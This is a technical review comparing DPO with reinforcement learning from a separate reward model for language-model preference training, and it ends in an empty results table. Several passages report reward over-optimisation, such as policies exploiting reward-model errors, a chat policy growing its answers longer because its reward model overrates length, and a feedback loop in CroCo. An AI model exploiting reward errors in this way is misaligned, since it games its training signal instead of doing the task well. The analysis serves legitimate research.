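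The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the simpler explanation that the reward model was bad. The reference summary for a new post can't be looked up from the references for old posts, so a reward model can at best learn which summaries resemble what people usually write. Much of the difference between two similar summaries may depend on the particular words one person happened to choose. If the reward model's rankings were close to random, online training would fail under almost any theory.

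Swamy and colleagues could have checked this by reporting how often the reward model agreed with the true ROUGE-L ranking on new posts. They could also have run the online round with true ROUGE-L scores. If that had improved the policy, the failure would have come from the reward model's errors. If the reward model had been fairly accurate and online training had still failed, that would have been much better evidence for their hypothesis.

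The offline pairs in this experiment already had many features of online pairs. The starting policy generated them, a consistent metric labelled them, and each pair contrasted the best and worst of 25 samples. Online training should therefore also help less here if its usual advantage comes from consistent labels or large contrasts.

Shi and colleagues cite the result as support for their theorem that online DPO may fail to improve on ordinary DPO when the policy is misspecified. This reading is also uncertain, because the theorem assumes that the online labels follow the true preferences, and a reward model without access to the reference is unlikely to provide such labels. The slight improvement from a second pass of DPO also suggests that the network could represent a better policy than the one it had after the first pass, though perhaps not the best one.

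### What a more decisive test would vary

Swamy and colleagues also argue that their hypothesis correctly predicts their other results. Adding prompts or changing the source of the labels doesn't alter how hard summaries are to judge or write, so online training should keep its advantage. This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because any explanation that those changes don't affect would predict the same thing. Online training's advantage may also have shrunk when GPT-4o labelled the starting model's own summaries, although the drop could be noise.

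A better test would vary the difficulty of writing while keeping answer length and reward model accuracy fixed. Researchers could compare two artificial rewards, one of which favours summaries that contain many words from a fixed list, which requires little planning. The other could favour summaries whose first word correctly states how many words follow. This is easy to check, but the policy has to plan the whole summary before choosing its first word. If the hypothesis is right and reward models learn both rules equally well, two-stage training should have a larger advantage with the counting rule.

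### Unlimited data and long tasks

If this explanation is right, the advantage of two-stage training should disappear with unlimited preference data, provided the pairs cover the possible answers. A misspecified policy, by contrast, can leave DPO worse no matter how many pairs it is trained on.

The evidence doesn't settle which prediction is right. In the GPT-2 experiments by Shi and colleagues, the reward model's lead shrank as the number of pairs grew, as the hypothesis predicts, but those experiments used at most 9,000 pairs. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap in win rates stayed roughly constant. They suggest that reward models may learn more complicated rewards as the data grows, while each reward remains simpler than its best policy. This may be true, but then a constant gap over any realistic range of data can't refute the hypothesis.

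Experiments with larger networks provide indirect evidence about misspecification. *Aletheia* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to judge computer code: DPO on a fixed dataset, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each new answer relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO's lead on a best-of-N test fell from 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 points with 14 billion, roughly as expected if small policies couldn't represent good behaviour. But the lead may also have shrunk because larger networks need fewer examples. The rewards also came from checkable outcomes, so GRPO received new information that DPO didn't have.

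Swamy and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning with a reward model will have a larger advantage on long tasks. A policy for a long conversation, a software task or a robot has to plan many steps ahead, while success may remain fairly easy to recognise. They leave this prediction for others to test.

Some theoretical results support the idea that judging needs fewer examples, but they don't clearly support the prediction about length. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, restates bounds from earlier work that compare learning a verifier with imitating experts. For $n$ examples and tasks of $H$ steps, the error bounds are of order

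$$\frac{H}{n} \;\text{ for the verifier}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n}} \;\text{ for imitation}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ measures how much the experts' solutions vary. The verifier's bound is an upper limit on its error, while the imitation bound is a lower limit. The verifier's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so it eventually becomes the smaller one.

However, the verifier's bound also grows with the length of the task. If $\sigma_e = 1$ and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier's bound falls below the imitation bound after 100 examples for a task of 10 steps, but only after 10,000 examples for a task of 100 steps. Longer tasks would favour the verifier only if the variation among expert solutions also grew quickly enough with length. The bounds compare a verifier with imitation of expert solutions, whereas DPO learns from preferences between good and bad answers. A direct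 test of the prediction would use the same preference pairs to train one model with DPO and another with a reward model and reinforcement learning, then check whether the gap between them grows with task length.

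## Experiments on why a separate reward model ranks answers better

Several of the explanations so far hold only if a separate reward model ranks answers better than the policy's implicit reward does. If both ranked answers equally well, a developer could use a DPO policy to score its own new answers and skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how DPO generalises to new kinds of data, although their first results suggested that DPO policies did about as well on such data as PPO policies. Later researchers fitted both kinds of reward to the same preference pairs and usually found that the separate model ranked answers better, but they disagree about why.

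### Three rewards fitted to the same summaries

DPO's implicit reward adds up scores token by token and uses a reference policy, while a separate reward model does neither. To study these differences one at a time, Swamy and colleagues trained a third model, whose reward is the answer's log-probability times a constant, with no reference policy. All three models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and made one pass through the Reddit preference pairs. The table shows roughly what probability each model gave to the labellers' choices on unseen pairs, where guessing would score 0.5.

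| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Scoring token by token lowers the result by 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.012 for the larger one. Adding the reference policy lowers it by a further 0.041 and 0.053, so the reference policy accounts for most of DPO's deficit. The hypothesis that judging is easier to learn than writing does not easily explain this, because both implicit rewards come from a policy that could write answers, yet the one without the reference policy does much better.

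However, the three models weren't fully matched. The separate reward model had a learning rate ten times higher than the other two, and the constant that multiplies the log-probabilities was 0.05 for DPO and 1/53 (about 0.019) for the model without a reference policy. These settings affect how confident a model is, and the likelihood depends on confidence as well as ranking. Suppose two models both order 70% of pairs correctly, but the first always gives its higher-ranked answer a 55% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 69%. The average probability they give to the labellers' choices is then 0.52 for the first and 0.58 for the second. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every answer, so a short run with a low learning rate could leave it underconfident.

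Best-of-N avoids this problem because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which answer wins. Swamy and colleagues used each reward to choose the best of up to 25 summaries, written either by the starting policy or by the DPO policy. When N was large enough, ranking the rewards by win rate gave the same order as ranking them by likelihood, for both policies and both model sizes. The implicit rewards therefore do rank answers worse, although the learning rate may be part of the reason.

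Using DPO's implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's summaries could improve the policy's output, so the policy was better at ranking summaries than at generating them. The implicit reward gives the highest scores to answers whose probability has risen most since the start of training, while the policy's most likely answer may be one that was already likely under the reference policy. Choosing with the separate reward model still gave significantly better summaries than choosing with the implicit reward.

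These results support the hypothesis that online training works better because reward models generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues didn't refute it but consider it incomplete, because it doesn't explain why two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs should generalise differently. They suggest that the implicit reward model has more to learn because it has to represent a policy.

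### New prompts and answers from other models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found that DPO's implicit reward ranks answers less accurately on unfamiliar data than a separate reward model does. They trained each of three chat models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

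On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about even, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Its lead was small, though, with the implicit reward's accuracy lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Because a new dataset usually brings both new prompts and a new style of answer, Lin and colleagues also tested the two changes separately with the 2-billion-parameter model. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To test new answers, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, but had versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers and GPT-4 choose the better of each pair. The separate reward model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to online training, where the policy's answers change while the prompts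 can stay the same.

The near tie on familiar data conflicts with the results of Swamy and colleagues, who found a gap there too. Differences in training may explain this. After searching for good settings for each method, Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes through the data and the separate reward model for one. Swamy and colleagues trained both for one pass.

### How each reward generalises from a training pair

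In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in an answer. They derive how one training step changes the reward of a new answer. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the last layer of each model, so the internal states (the vectors of numbers the network computes as it reads) stay fixed.

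Let $h(x,y)$ be the internal state after the network has read prompt $x$ and answer $y$. If a separate reward model trains on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$, the reward of a new answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$ changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The reward for a new answer therefore rises if the network represents it more like the preferred answer than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer is "yes", with internal state $(1, 0.2)$, and the rejected one is "no", with $(-1, 0.2)$. Their difference is $(2, 0)$. If "sure" has the state $(0.9, 0.3)$ and "nope" has $(-0.8, 0.4)$, their inner products with this difference are 1.8 and $-1.6$. The reward therefore rises for "sure" and falls for "nope", even though neither appeared in training.

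If training changes only the last layer, an implicit reward doesn't generalize from "yes" and "no" to "sure" and "nope". That layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on "yes" and "no" changes only their two rows. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" may still change, because all the probabilities must sum to one, but they change by the same factor, so the implicit reward still gives them equal scores.

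For longer answers, the effect can be worse than a tie. The change in an implicit reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, with $a$ from a training answer and $a'$ from the new one. Each term multiplies the inner product of the internal states just before the two tokens by the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a'=a] - p(a') - p'(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,p'(v)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a'=a]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions in the training answer and the new answer, respectively. Terms from the preferred answer count positively and those from the rejected answer negatively.

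Suppose the model gives "agree" a 40% chance and "concur" a 30% chance at both positions, and divides the rest among many other words. The sum in the formula is then about 0.25. If the preferred answer contains "agree", the coefficient is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.45$ for a new answer that also contains "agree", and $-0.3 - 0.4 + 0.25 = -0.45$ for a new answer that contains "concur". If the internal states are similar, training therefore lowers the reward of the synonym by as much as it raises the reward of the original word. By the same calculation, training raises the reward of a paraphrase of a rejected answer.

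Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token answers, again with fixed internal states. Both kinds of reward learn to order every training pair correctly. On pairs of answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy however long training lasts. The separate model eventually ranks correctly at least every pair that would be ranked correctly by the line through the internal states that separates the training answers by the widest margin. It can still do badly if this line doesn't capture how the network represents good and bad answers.

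In a real network, training also changes the internal states, so "sure" could become more likely after training on "yes". Razin and colleagues also mention Im and Li's more favourable result, a proof that implicit rewards generalise well to new prompts if the answers stay the same.

### Tests with reworded answers

To test the theory in a real network, Razin and colleagues trained every layer of four small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred answers expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

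An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that training led the implicit reward to rank answers in the wrong order when they used the new wording, as the formula for longer answers predicts. The result held for several learning rates and values of $\beta$. But the training data contained only eight answers, so a model could fit them by memorising a few words, whereas the answers in a real dataset express approval and disapproval in thousands of ways.

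The larger experiment used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained with three random seeds on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to maths problems. For UltraFeedback, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, they tested new wording with a different collection of maths solutions. The table shows the share of answer pairs each reward ordered correctly.

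| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

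The maths results fit the theory closely. Both rewards were nearly perfect on solutions from the familiar collection, but the implicit reward did little better than chance on the other collection. However, the collections may differ in more than wording, for instance in the kinds of mistakes in the wrong solutions.

The chat results are less clear. If sensitivity to wording caused the gap, rewording the answers should widen it, but the gap shrank from 10.6 points to 6.3. The separate model lost about 35% of its advantage over guessing, and the implicit reward lost about 30%. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that new UltraFeedback pairs already differ from the training pairs mainly in wording, so the gap appears before any rewording. They may be right, but the paraphrase test is then less informative, because either a wider or a narrower gap could fit the theory.

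The implicit reward was also about 10 points more accurate when the test moved from chat to maths and code, so separate reward models don't always generalise better. They do better when the subject stays the same but the wording changes, as happens when a policy writes new answers to the prompts in its preference data. Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit rewards did better on new subjects.

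They also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. One is that a separate reward model reads the internal state only at the end of an answer, while an implicit reward depends on the states along the way, which may be misleading because the answer isn't finished. The other is that the reference policy in the implicit reward causes the gap. The gap remained both when they trained separate models on the state at every token and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. Given the Reddit likelihoods, the reference policy may still contribute, but it can't be the only cause.

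A generative reward model reads a finished answer and is asked whether it is good, and the probability that it replies "Yes" becomes the reward. This model coped with new wording about as well as the usual reward model, although it uses the language model's ordinary output layer instead of a scoring head, so the scoring head can't be essential. A model seems to generalise better when its reward comes from judging the answer than when its reward is the probability of writing the answer's own words.

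### Whether an implicit reward has to learn to write

If judging is easier to learn than writing, an implicit reward might rank answers badly because its network has to learn both. Razin and colleagues prove that it can learn to judge without learning to write. Suppose a task has correct and incorrect answers, and an implicit reward puts every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$. The probability of writing a correct answer need not rise by more than a factor of

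$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and a margin of 0.05, the factor is 2.7. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still write a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 ten-point networks, each paired with a correct and an incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward identified the correct route 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%. When asked to write routes, the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its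 training data.

This is good evidence that a model can rank pairs accurately without being able to write good answers. However, the task suits implicit rewards, because a wrong step is visible as soon as it appears, so a sum of token scores can penalise it there. The pairs may also have been easy to rank. The average network had about 17 of the 45 possible connections, so if the incorrect routes were random orderings, most of their steps would have been invalid, and a rough count of valid steps would have been enough to tell the routes apart.

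The theorem also depends on a small margin. If an implicit reward puts every correct answer above every incorrect one by $\delta$, the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A margin of 1, which corresponds to 73% confidence, multiplies the odds by at least 485 million if $\beta = 0.05$, and by at least about $10^{43}$ if $\beta = 0.01$, as in the main experiment. Unless correct routes were almost impossibly rare to begin with, a policy with this margin would write them most of the time. The trained policies wrote none, so their implicit rewards probably had small margins or were high for wrong answers unlike those in the data.

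An implicit reward that judges every possible answer correctly and confidently must therefore come from a policy that writes well, which supports part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. But researchers measure the accuracy of both kinds of reward on a limited set of pairs, and Razin and colleagues are right that high accuracy on those pairs doesn't require a policy to write well.

Swamy and colleagues don't address this objection in the version of their paper submitted to ICLR 2026. They come closest when they argue that a DPO policy has to learn the value of what may follow each token.

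### Predictions that would separate the two explanations

Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing good answers may contribute to the gap between policies trained by DPO and by reinforcement learning, but they deny that it explains why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately than separate reward models do. They add that sensitivity to wording could also make DPO policies worse, because DPO may reward a phrase without rewarding other ways to say the same thing.

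The explanations make different predictions for very short answers. If the gap in ranking comes from the difficulty of writing, it should disappear for one-word answers, which require no planning. If it comes from sensitivity to wording, it should remain whenever the test uses words missing from the training pairs. The experiment with two-word summaries, in which online DPO added almost nothing, seems to favour the first prediction. But Swamy and colleagues reported only the quality of the policies, not how well each reward ranked the summaries, and they didn't control whether the words were new.

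A better experiment would vary the difficulty of writing an answer and the familiarity of its words independently. Researchers could choose two tasks whose answers are equally easy to judge, but only one of which requires planning ahead to write. They would train the separate reward model and the implicit reward on pairs that use half of a list of synonyms, then test them on both halves. If the implicit reward relies on wording, it should do worse with unfamiliar synonyms on both tasks. If it suffers from the difficulty of writing, it should do worse on the planning task even with familiar words. Researchers could then train a policy against each reward to measure how much either weakness affects the answers users see.

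### From better rankings to better policies

Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran further rounds of DPO on the model's own answers to new prompts. In one run a separate reward model labelled the answers, and in the other DPO's implicit reward did. Both rewards were learned from the same original preference pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

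| Source of the labels | Before preference training | After DPO | After one online round | After two online rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

This comparison nearly separates the benefit of the reward model from that of fresh answers. Two online rounds added 1.0 point to the DPO result with the implicit reward and 3.8 points with the separate model, so most of the gain depended on which reward was used to label the answers. The experiment covered only one small model and one benchmark, and the new prompts may have favoured the separate model because it generalises better. Still, this is some of the best evidence that the difference in ranking affects the final policy.

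More accurate rankings don't always produce a better policy, partly because of over-optimisation, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes. Even a mistake that hardly affects accuracy can make the policy much worse. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others, which score equally. If the test pairs come from the reference policy, that answer appears in about one pair in 5,000, so the mistake lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Yet with $\beta = 1$, the soft-optimal policy writes the bad answer 69% of the time.

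The best-of-25 tests would rarely reveal such a mistake, because they move the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of only about 2.3. The DPO and HyPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries had moved by 27 to 69. A reward model that chooses well among 25 answers could still be a poor guide for long training. Direct training can also over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this explained a slight late decline in one of their experiments, and Huang and colleagues later saw DPO's win rate collapse when training was long or the penalty was weak.

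A reward model can also order every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), another paper led by Razin, studies how long policy-gradient methods such as PPO take to raise the true reward. If the scores have low variance over the answers the policy tends to write, meaning the reward model scores them all nearly the same, the objective is almost flat and progress is slow.

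Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy writes each a third of the time. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, in the correct order. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which swaps the best two. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the first policy-gradient step against the less accurate model raises the true reward about 60 times as much, because that model scores the bad answer far below the good ones. A developer could fix this example by multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50, but that wouldn't help if its scores varied widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

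Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. A benchmark that measures only accuracy on fixed pairs can't detect this. In chat and maths experiments by Razin and colleagues, separate reward models gave answers scores that were further apart than implicit rewards did, even after adjustment for the overall scale of the scores. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for separate models and 0.81 for implicit rewards. The larger gap should make separate models better suited to policy-gradient training.

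Reward variance can't explain the main result on Reddit summaries, however, because online DPO doesn't use the raw scores, as Swamy and colleagues note.

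## Comparisons of whole training pipelines and published recipes

In the matched experiments on Reddit summaries, online DPO led by about 6 points. In other studies, the advantage of online training ranges from more than 20 points to less than 1, and sometimes direct training does better. The gaps are largest in experiments where the online method also received information that the offline method lacked.

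### Training on older and newer answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether the training answers come from the latest version of the policy. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A second copy of the model, the generator, wrote the training answers. In offline DPO, the generator never changed. In online DPO, it received the policy's new parameters after every update, and in semi-online DPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also trained a policy online with GRPO.

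For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several answers to each prompt, and the DPO runs trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For maths, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, and the DPO runs trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. GPT-4o judged the chat results below. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are both chat benchmarks, and AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length.

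| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval, but only by 5.0 and 3.2 points on the maths tests. Slightly out-of-date answers did almost as well as fresh ones in most tests. Even training with a generator 100 updates behind gave a score of 58.9 on Math500. Whether the answers were old or new mattered much more than whether training used online DPO or GRPO.

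The chat result does little to resolve the puzzle, because the reward model was trained on other preference data, not on the offline pairs. Each score it gave to a new answer in the online run could pass on more of what it had learned from that data, while the offline run received scores only for the starting model's answers. The online run was therefore closer to collecting new labels during training than to reusing a fixed set.

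The maths result may be closer to the puzzle, even though a program supplied the rewards. The program checked only the final answer, and an offline pair with a correct solution already contains that answer, so anyone with the pair could predict the program's verdict on later attempts. New information comes mainly from problems the starting model failed to solve, which gave no offline pair but which an improved policy might solve later. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths and chat together, about half the maths problems in each batch gave no pair because the attempts were all right or all wrong.

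Long training may also have put offline DPO at a disadvantage. The chat runs lasted 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes through the prompts, whereas Huang and colleagues had seen DPO's win rate collapse after a few passes. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the version of each policy that scored the highest length-adjusted reward on separate prompts.

Online training against the reward model on chat alone also made the policy worse at math. Its score fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Its answers also grew longer, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers ran this test only for online DPO, so it isn't clear whether offline DPO would have had the same effect.

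### A case where fresh answers did not help

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, used a similar design and found the opposite. Skywork, an existing reward model, scored 16 answers to each prompt for both offline and online DPO. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline, and its results were much more erratic.

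The paper's explanation is over-optimisation through a feedback loop. As the policy writes more answers with a feature that the reward model overrates, the reward model has more chances to reward it. Offline pairs contain the same bias, but the policy can't produce new answers that exploit it. This explanation is plausible, especially if the reward model is less reliable in some languages than in others. If it is right, the reward model's scores should have kept rising while the quality of the answers stalled. If the scores stalled too, unsuitable training settings would be a more likely cause.

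As before, the online side had access to more of the reward model's judgments. Here that access didn't help, so fresh scores don't guarantee a better policy.

### Fixed pairs and a simulated human judge

Tang and colleagues gave online and offline training the same information about preferences. They first trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for people and had it relabel the pairs in four datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a preference model with 770 million parameters to the same pairs and used it to label the policy's own answers. The policies also had 770 million parameters each. The larger preference model then judged the results.

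Both sides used identity preference optimisation (IPO). Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of two answers differ by a fixed amount, so margins that grow without limit can't explain the results.

The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets. The difference was clear for Reddit summaries and helpfulness, but slight for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users compare two models. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain these results, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for them and only one for the online runs.

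To test whether better coverage explained the gap, they trained a new policy offline on all the answers and labels that an online run had used, but in shuffled order. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, but on Chatbot Arena it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that slightly outdated answers work nearly as well as fresh ones.

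In another experiment, the large preference model labeled pairs of answers from policies that had finished online training, and these pairs became the offline data. This offline run had better answers and new information about preferences, yet it improved only slightly on the starting model. Both answers in each pair were unlike anything the starting policy would write. Offline training worked better when at least one answer came from the starting policy.

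Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling, where the training answers come from the current policy, is essential. Disagreement between human labellers can't have caused the gap on Reddit summaries in this study, because a single model labelled all the offline pairs. The shuffled pairs covered the same answers as the online run, so coverage can't be the whole cause either.

Coverage did seem to matter more with a simpler loss, which only imitates the better answer in each pair. With this loss, training on the shuffled pairs gave about the same results as online training, so order may matter mainly for losses that also make some answers less likely. An answer worth making less likely late in training may be one that the starting policy rarely writes.

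Differences in the offline data may explain why Swamy and colleagues found an online advantage even though their policy wrote all its answers before training began. Their human-labelled summaries came from many models, whereas Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on both answers in every pair, so the original pairs already resembled its output. Online training on Reddit summaries may have helped Swamy and colleagues' policy by supplying answers more like its own, and Tang and colleagues' policy by keeping the answers current as the policy changed.

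Tang and colleagues also compared how well the models ranked answers. The small preference model ordered 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies reached about 70% at best. The preference model may have had an easier task because it reads both answers at once. Offline policies that ranked answers better didn't write noticeably better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers but ranked the original pairs no better than chance, so a policy can learn to write well without learning to rank answers it would no longer write.

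Increasing the policy's size narrowed the gap only slowly, even at 11 billion parameters. If the gap existed mainly because the policies were too small to represent good behaviour, a fourteenfold increase in size should probably have narrowed it more.

### Tasks where good answers are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when on-policy samples are useful. They invented three tasks in which an answer's true reward depends only on its length:

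- The shortest answer is best, although the starting policy rarely writes very short answers.
- An answer of average length is best, which the starting policy often writes.
- The shortest answer is best, and most answers in the preference data are much shorter than the starting policy's.

The reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline policies, so the online policies received no extra information about preferences. Online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and ended with better answers in both tasks that reward short answers. When answers of average length were best, all the methods did about equally well.

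A numerical example shows why sampling fresh answers during training might help. Suppose the starting policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 40. Only about one answer in 740 is shorter than 80 words, so the policy is rarely trained on such answers. If early training lowers the mean to 140, one new answer in 15 is that short, while sampling from the starting policy would still produce only one in 740.

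This could explain why the advantage varies so much between datasets. If the starting policy already writes good answers fairly often, old samples include enough of them to learn from. Tang and colleagues found small gaps on two of their datasets, which would fit this explanation only if good answers were more common there. They didn't investigate whether they were.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. Online methods that trained on fresher samples got higher scores from a reward model that stood in for people. This supports the claim about freshness on a more realistic task, but the test compares online runs with one another, not with offline DPO. In their simplest experiment, with ten-token answers, the online learner could query the true reward. Its success there is not evidence about the puzzle, because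 those queries provide new information.

They also offer a more general theory, which is that reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking", meaning it can concentrate on a few good answers instead of spreading probability over all of them. DPO behaves similarly because it lowers the probability of rejected answers. The theory is therefore better at explaining why both methods beat plain imitation of preferred answers than why online training beats DPO.

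### PPO and DPO on the same labelled pairs

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a much broader set of tests in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on each of five preference datasets. DPO used the labelled pairs directly, while PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model of the same size fitted to the same pairs. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

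| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, but by an average of only 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered far more. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored 6.3 points higher than DPO trained on Chatbot Arena.

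The results also differed by skill. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that DPO may suffer because it can't explore beyond a fixed set of answers. They also found that the PPO models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems far more often, which could explain some of the reasoning improvement. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares whole answers, PPO led by 3.4 points. That test is more like the Reddit summary test, so the difference between a 6-point gap and a 0.7-point gap may partly reflect what the benchmarks measure.

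A larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8. This comparison no longer gives both sides the same information, because the larger reward model started from a checkpoint with more knowledge. It was also much better at picking good answers. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers improved the starting model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. Yet Ivison and colleagues got only a small improvement from training against it, mostly in maths.

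They repeated the comparison starting from Llama 3. They write that DPO did better, but their reported scores are 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO, so the lead was again under a point.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports larger differences. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The reward model learned from preference data, and people did not label the policy's new answers.

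The researchers also tried DPO on answers the model itself had written, labelled by a learned reward model. PPO's lead over this version was smaller, at 36% to 28%. A separate reward model, not used in any of the training, gave average scores of 0.611 to ordinary DPO, 0.678 to the version with new answers and 0.718 to PPO. New answers and labels therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap in score between ordinary DPO and PPO.

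They attribute DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the policy writes. To test this, they used SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. A model fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference data, the rate rose to 71.8%. This fits their explanation, but fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly, so reducing the mismatch may not have caused all of the improvement.

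The gap was very large on programming problems, but this comparison is much less useful because PPO learned from accurate new feedback. It received a reward whenever its program passed all the tests for a problem, while DPO had only correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The results below are for a model with 34 billion parameters on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and could submit 10 of them.

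| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
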